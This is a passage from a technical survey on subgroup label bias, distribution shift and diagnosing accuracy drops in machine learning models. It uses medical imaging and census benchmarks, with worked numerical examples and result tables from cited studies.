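### Errors concentrated in one group

Wiles and colleagues tested random noise, which affects every group at the same rate. Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the rare groups. When they raised the noise there from 10% to 60%, the worst-group accuracy of kNN-RAD on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, even though the flipped labels made up only about 3% of the training set. Once more than half of a group's labels are wrong, a vote among its members favours the wrong label. POTER still reached 78.3%, helped by correct labels in its reference set.

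Medical imaging researchers had been studying a version of this failure, underdiagnosis in one group of patients, for several years when Jo and colleagues called it overlooked.

#### Why the test set can hide the harm

In medical data, the same doctors often label the training and test images. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women have a disease, and the doctors miss the 60 with faint signs but label all the men correctly. Model A finds every sick patient. Model B has learned to reproduce the doctors' labels, so it finds every sick man but only the 140 women with clear signs.

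| | Accuracy for women, recorded labels | Accuracy for women, true labels | Sick women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 100% | 200 of 200 |
| Model B | 100% | 94% | 140 of 200 |

Both models are 100% accurate for men. On the recorded labels, model B therefore looks perfect for both sexes, while model A looks worse for women. More test data from the same doctors would not change this. Random labeling mistakes are less misleading, because a model cannot learn to copy them.

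#### How easily the network can recognise the group

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, relabelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. For each of the eleven pairs of medical dataset and attribute described earlier, they trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested them all on the original labels. This experiment produced the result Jones and Glocker report, that accuracy did not fall significantly where separability was below 0.9. Above that level, the loss grew mainly in the group with the wrong labels.

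Separability changes which patients the wrong labels harm. Let p be the true probability of disease given an X-ray, and suppose the wrong labels affect only women. A network that recognises the patient's sex learns 0.75 · p for women, so it wrongly predicts "healthy" for women with p between 50% and 67%. If it cannot recognise sex, and women are half of the patients, it learns 0.875 · p for everyone. The affected range shrinks to between 50% and 57%, but it now includes men. A comparison of accuracy by sex would then show no gap, even though the labels had harmed both.

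After training, Jones and colleagues tested how well a new last layer could predict the group from each network's features. Where separability was higher, networks trained on the altered labels encoded more information about the group. With the original labels, the association was not significant.

#### Group size and the decision threshold

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) also varied the size of the affected group in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. Their network classified breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. They grouped the images either by which of three manufacturers made the machine, which a network could identify perfectly, or into three random groups, which a network could not tell apart at all. In one group at a time, they changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the patients in the less dense of the two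 dense categories.

At the chosen decision threshold, the network classified 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" as dense. The table gives the share of truly dense images in the affected group that the network classified as dense.

| Affected group | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random group | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
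| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

For the two small manufacturers, most of the harm came from training. The network learned a different rule for their images, and the threshold depended mainly on Hologic. When Hologic's labels were wrong, the network's scores shifted for all manufacturers, and setting the threshold on correct labels largely compensated for the shift.

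Setting the threshold on wrong labels made the harm much worse. About 19% of the images labelled "not dense" were actually dense. If the network had flagged 90% of them, those images alone would have produced an apparent false positive rate of about 17%. To bring that rate down to 10%, the threshold had to rise until the network found only about half of the dense images from Hologic machines.

With the random group, wrong validation labels lowered detection to about 83% in all three groups, again without a gap between them. Stanley and colleagues tried only one size of random group, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of size and separability. They also assumed that the original density labels were correct.

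### Hard examples

A correctly labelled example from a common group can also have a high loss because it is difficult. Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, found this in photographs of skin lesions. In the original data, bandages appeared only next to benign lesions. The researchers added artificial bandages to a small number of malignant ones, which became the rare group.

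Of the skin images that an ERM network got wrong, only 1.05% to 2.75% belonged to that group. JTT's accuracy on it was 55.0%, about the same as ERM's 55.6%. In Waterbirds, the share was 19.1%, so JTT's success there depends partly on the birds being easy to classify once the background no longer misleads the network. Liu and colleagues found that MultiNLI's worst group made up 2.2% of the error set, closer to the share in the skin images, and 1.0% of the training data. JTT still raised that group's accuracy by almost five points.

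Differences in difficulty between groups caused problems for GroupDRO even though it was given the group labels. It gave extra weight to the two groups without bandages because their training loss fell more slowly than the rare group's. Adding the correction for group size described earlier moved the weight to the rare group and raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 80.3%. On a second skin dataset, with 18 groups defined by diagnosis and skin type, the worst-performing group was not one that Kumar and colleagues had expected the bias to harm.

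Wrong, rare and hard examples call for different treatment, but the available signals only partly tell them apart:

| Reason for the high loss | Network's uncertainty | Labels of nearest neighbours | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group | High, if the network also uses the core features | Agree, if the features separate the classes | More weight or more examples |
| Wrong label | Usually low | Usually disagree | Correct the label or reduce its weight |
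| Hard to classify | High | Mixed | Better features or a clearer image |

Uncertainty is useful for excluding wrong labels, but it can't distinguish a rare example from a hard one. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) also notes that signs of bias mix with label noise and intrinsic difficulty. It compares several representations of the same data, since a pattern unclear in one may be clearer in another.

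Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that common measures of an example's difficulty mostly reflect its spurious features. They score the difficulty of the core and spurious features separately and use the scores to select training examples, keeping as little as 10% of the data. Separate scores could in principle distinguish rare examples from hard ones, because a rare example such as a clear photograph of a waterbird on land is difficult only if the network judges it by the background.

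## Telling the causes apart when accuracy falls in tabular data

In the experiments so far, researchers usually knew what had changed because they had changed it themselves. Someone whose deployed model gets worse has to infer the cause from the data. Tabular data makes this harder because it includes only the columns somebody chose to record.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts between places and years in five census and traffic datasets. Their benchmark, WhyShift, pairs a source that supplies the training data with a target where the model is used. For each pair, they split the drop in accuracy into a part due to changes in the inputs (X) and a part due to changes in outcomes among rows with the same inputs (Y|X).

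### Splitting a drop in accuracy

The split comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Outcomes can only be compared at inputs that occur in both datasets, so they define a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source P and the target Q. If R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's average losses at x in each, the change in average loss is

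E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E_S is an average over S. The middle term is the Y|X part, because the mix of inputs stays fixed while the outcomes change. The other two terms make up the X part. One is large when hard but familiar inputs become more common, and the other when the model does badly on inputs that were rare in training.

Suppose the only input is whether a person is over 25:

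| | Share of source | Share of target | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Over 25 | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The average error rises by 20 points, from 14% on the source to 34% on the target. For both ages, p · q / (p + q) is 0.16, so S is half young and half old. On that mix, the source error rates average 20% and the target error rates average 25%. The three terms are therefore 6 points (14% to 20%), 5 points (20% to 25%) and 9 points (25% to 34%). The first and third terms attribute 15 points to the change in X, and the second attributes 5 points to the change in Y|X.

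The split depends partly on the choice of S. Only the older group's outcomes changed, by 10 points, and that group makes up half of S. The same change would count for 8 points if averaged over the target population and 2 points if averaged over the source population. Cai and colleagues report that other reasonable definitions of S led to similar conclusions in practice.

When the data has many columns, they estimate S by training a classifier to tell source rows from target rows. Each source row gets a weight that rises with its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target row gets a weight that rises with its estimated probability of coming from the source. They tested this on census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The table's three middle columns show the parts of the accuracy drop in percentage points.

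| Source and target | Harder familiar inputs | Changed outcomes | Rare or new inputs | Remedy, and accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education not recorded | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Record education: 61% to 70% |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages: 66% to 73% |
| Mostly people up to 25, to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the source: 69% to 80% |

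The same method can show why a remedy fails. On satellite images, Cai and colleagues applied the formula to a network's features instead of its raw inputs. ERM's accuracy fell 7.4 points from source to target, all of it due to a change in the features. DANN, which trains the network to produce similar features for source and target, cut that part of the drop to 1.7 points. But the part due to a change in outcomes given the features rose from zero to 5.3 points, so the total drop hardly changed.

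### What WhyShift found

WhyShift's main comparison covers 22 algorithms, with 200 settings each, on seven source-target pairs. The accuracy drop is for the best XGBoost model. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The last column shows how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy across all the models, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

| Source and target | Prediction | Drop in points | Y\|X share of the drop | R² |
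|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Changed address within a year | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York State, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
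| Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially by reversing an 80/20 mix of ages, because large X shifts were so rare in the natural data. Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, according to the results section (the introduction gives 80%). Since the count leaves out smaller drops, it describes serious failures rather than shifts in general. Many pairs also share a state, so the pairs are not independent.

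Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns cause Y|X changes in tabular data. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to name the object, but a census row omits much of what determines an income. After finding that college-educated people in business, legal and teaching jobs had some of the largest Y|X changes between California and Puerto Rico, they added a column for English proficiency, which reduced the accuracy drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column made no significant difference for South Dakota.

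Popular fairness benchmarks, by contrast, show little change in Y|X. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women, it did almost as well as a model trained on the smallest group. These benchmarks therefore barely test whether a method can handle a change in Y|X.

#### How the robust methods did

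No family of methods was consistently best. GroupDRO, CVaR-DRO and related methods were competitive on three of the seven pairs and weak on the others. JTT, subsampling, reweighting and methods designed for fairness did about as well as plain XGBoost. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost had competitive target accuracy on six pairs, but their accuracy fell as much from source to target as that of other models.

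This was a hard test for methods that rely on groups. For most datasets, the only group annotation they received was sex, and balancing men and women cannot make up for a missing language column. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the method from that of the base model, because the DRO methods used neural networks while the balancing methods used XGBoost.

Choosing settings on labelled target data clearly helped the DRO methods and the tree ensembles, but did little for the balancing methods. Adding 250 labelled rows from the part of the Puerto Rican population with large Y|X changes also improved accuracy, and did so more than adding 250 random ones.

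### When the inputs barely overlap

If no input occurs in both datasets, S does not exist and the formula is invalid. If the datasets overlap slightly, the formula still gives an answer, but one based on very few people. Suppose 99% of the source is young, 99% of the target is old, and the remaining 1% of each is middle-aged. S then consists entirely of middle-aged people. If outcomes changed for old people, the formula would attribute the resulting drop in accuracy to new inputs, because the source has no old people to compare them with.

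For the model trained only on people up to 25, the Y|X part of the accuracy drop was zero, but that figure covers only young people. It doesn't measure whether older people have different outcomes from young people whose rows are otherwise identical.

Estimates are also noisy when the inputs overlap only slightly, because a few rows get most of the weight. Even between West Virginia and Maryland, where many inputs overlap, the 6.3-point estimate had a standard error of about one point.

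### When only the mix has changed

A change in the proportions of groups or classes can by itself produce a large Y|X part, which would otherwise suggest that outcomes now arise differently. In the example of the missing education column, suppose that among people who are alike in every recorded column, 80% of graduates and 40% of others have jobs in both states. If graduates make up 20% of these people in West Virginia and 50% in Maryland, the group's overall employment rate is 48% in West Virginia and 60% in Maryland.

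A model without the education column predicts "no job" for all of them, and its accuracy falls from 52% in West Virginia to 40% in Maryland. The whole 12-point drop is counted as a change in Y|X. But a degree has the same effect in both states, and a model with the education column would be right 64% of the time in West Virginia and 70% in Maryland. The drop comes from a proportion shift between unrecorded groups, people with and without degrees, rather than from a change in how people find work.

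Class proportions have the same effect even when no column is missing. Take a medical test that is positive for 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and let the share of sick patients rise from 10% to 30%:

| | 10% sick | 30% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick among those with a positive test | 47% | 77% |
| Sick among those with a negative test | 2% | 9% |

The test works exactly as before, but P(y | x) has changed for both test results. The classifier with the best training accuracy predicts that everyone is healthy, so its error rate is the share of people who are sick, which rises from 10% to 30%. The formula splits this 20-point increase into 2.5, 11.7 and 5.8 points, and attributes the 11.7 points (59%) to the change in Y|X.

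Repeating the calculation with the label in place of the inputs can reveal this. The method from Cai and colleagues allows any variable in that role. In both populations, the classifier is always right about healthy patients and always wrong about sick ones, so the middle term becomes zero and the change in class mix accounts for the whole drop.

By the same reasoning, splitting by the label and attribute together would test for a pure proportion shift. Anything left in the middle term would have to come from within-group shift or wrong labels. WhyShift's percentages come from splitting by inputs, so they don't show how much of the Y|X part comes from changed group proportions.

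### Comparing scores between groups

People also look for causes by scoring a model separately on each group. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out which scores should be equal across groups when the model is as good as its inputs allow. They use "shift" to mean a difference between groups in one population, as in the medical classification.

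| Shift between groups | What differs | What stays the same | Equal if the model doesn't know the group | Equal if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(x) | P(y given x) | Calibration | Calibration |
| Outcome | P(y given x) | P(x) | Nothing guaranteed | Calibration |
| Label | P(y) | P(x given y) | Sensitivity and specificity | Calibration |
| Presentation | P(x given y) | P(y) | Nothing guaranteed | Calibration |

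Calibration is equal when a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to the same actual rate in every group. Sensitivity is the share of sick people the model classifies as sick, and specificity is the share of healthy people it classifies as healthy.

None of the four cases guarantees equal average accuracy. If the medical test's two prevalence figures belong to two groups, and a model flags every positive result, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90% in both. Its accuracy is 89% in the healthier group and 87% in the other, and its precision is 47% and 77%, respectively. Someone who looked only at precision would think the model was far worse for the healthier group.

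Unequal scores across groups don't identify the cause, because a model that makes the best possible use of group membership can show equal calibration and unequal sensitivity under all four shifts. Bias in who enters the dataset is another possible cause, and the data alone may not reveal it.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to match one group's distribution of inputs, labels or predicted risks, then checking whether the difference in scores disappears. Suppose a model is right on 95% of clear cases and 65% of unclear ones. It scores 92% on a group with 10% unclear cases and 83% on a group with 40%. Reweighting the population to 40% unclear cases also gives 83%, so the difference in inputs explains the gap.

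That result does not rule out a problem with the model. The model might do badly on unclear cases because it saw too few of them, and in that case the reweighted comparison would look the same. Controlling for inputs also appears to explain the whole drop in accuracy, whatever its real cause, when the group can be predicted almost perfectly from the inputs, as sex can from chest X-rays.

In census data grouped by race and ethnicity, inputs explained more of the differences between groups when predicting income than when predicting public health insurance. Giving the model each person's group improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group but had less effect on the income predictions. The insurance data give stronger evidence that outcomes differ between groups even when people have the same recorded inputs.

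### Attributing a drop to mechanisms

A finding that "the inputs changed" is of limited use when there are thirty columns. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the drop more finely, with the help of a causal graph showing which variables influence which. Each variable's distribution given its causes is one mechanism. They compute how the loss would change if only some mechanisms moved from source to target, and give each mechanism its Shapley value:

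average, over all orders of change, of the extra loss when this mechanism changes

Two mechanisms can be changed in two orders. In the age example, changing the ages first adds 12 points, and then changing the outcomes adds 8. In the reverse order, the outcomes add 2 points and the ages add 18. The averages are 15 points for the ages (X) and 5 for the outcomes (Y|X), which happen to match the earlier split because the two age mixes mirror each other.

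The graph matters because different causes can produce the same drop. Zhang and colleagues compare a case where x causes y with one where y causes x. In each, the average of the cause moves from μ₁ to μ₂, and a model that predicts φ · x loses exactly the same amount:

(1 − φ)² · (μ₂² − μ₁²)

Labelled data from both places could still separate these two cases, since P(y | x) stays the same in one and P(x | y) stays the same in the other. If both mechanisms change, neither conditional distribution stays the same, and the causal direction can be determined only from outside knowledge.

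In their hospital example, a model predicts deaths in intensive care. Its training data came from the Midwest, and they also had data from 250 patients in the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the training data. The method assigned 29.5% of the loss in performance to age, and adding older Midwestern patients reduced the loss by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients, either alone or combined with the Midwestern data. For tumour images from Camelyon17, Zhang and colleagues assigned most of the drop between hospitals to a shift in X, which fits the benefit that Wiles and colleagues found from augmentation and DANN.

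However, the user must know the full graph and observe every variable in it, and everything in the target must also occur in the source. A missing education column violates the requirement to observe every variable, and Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns caused most of the large accuracy drops they found.

#### Tools that need no causal graph

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides the drop in accuracy among individual variables without needing a causal graph. SHIFT, a later method from the same group, is described in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025). It first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than the user tolerates because of a change in X or in Y|X. If so, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain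 the loss.

They also studied health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana, where accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average. It fell by 19.4 points in one subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, and demographic variables could explain that drop. Updating the model only for this subgroup, using only those variables, raised AUROC from 69.2% to 74.8%. Retraining the model for everyone gave 73.0%, and the confidence intervals of the two updates overlap.

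In a second case, a model that predicts hospital readmission lost 6.1 points when it moved to another hospital, and SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits under both X and Y|X. The cause was a difference in how the two hospitals extracted this number from their records. Once Singh and colleagues corrected it, the X shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

SHIFT flags a variable when the data fail to rule it out as an explanation for the drop in accuracy. Small datasets rule out few variables, so a flag is a reason to investigate a variable but doesn't establish that it explains the drop.

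### What data each diagnosis needs

Most of these methods need labels from the place where the model is used, and those may arrive months late or never. Without them, many companies watch for drift in the inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, notes that drift statistics also react to harmless changes, and suggests methods based on disagreement between models as a more robust alternative. *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions by subgroup, but predictions can change without becoming less accurate. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems showing that, in general, a model's decline cannot be predicted from unlabelled data, so any such estimate rests on an assumption about the cause.

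*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that assumption matters. The paper's model predicts which users will leave a music service. When users listen less, more of them leave. But a failed join between two database tables can also record active users as having zero activity. If 100 inactive users have a 60% chance of leaving and 900 active users have a 10% chance, a fault that records half of the active users as inactive lowers the leaving rate among users recorded as inactive from 60% to 19%, which is a large change in Y|X even though no user's behavior has changed.

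The table gives the error of two ways of estimating the model's current F1 score without new labels. Reweighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport assumes that only how the data was recorded changed, so it pairs each new row with an old one and gives it the old row's label.

| What happened | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
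| Half of the rows lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened together, assuming no change worked best of the three. Leest and colleagues instead use records of the data pipeline to find the faults, reproduce them on old labelled data, and then adjust for the population. This generally improved the estimates, though the faults in their experiments were simulated.

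| Diagnosis | Labels from use? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in the inputs | No | Inputs from both datasets |
| X and Y\|X split | Yes | Inputs that overlap |
| Split by class | Yes | Every class present in both datasets |
| Split by group | Yes | Attribute annotations in both, with shared groups |
| Controlled comparison of groups | Yes | Group annotations, and knowledge of how people entered the data |
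| Shapley values of mechanisms | Yes | Full causal graph, all variables recorded, no new inputs |
| SHIFT | Yes | A minimum subgroup size and a tolerated loss |
| Reproducing pipeline faults | No | Old labelled data and records of the pipeline |

All the methods that use labels rely on the labels being correct, so missed diagnoses at a new hospital can look like a real change in Y|X. Telling them apart requires checking the labels, for example by getting a second diagnosis for a sample of patients.
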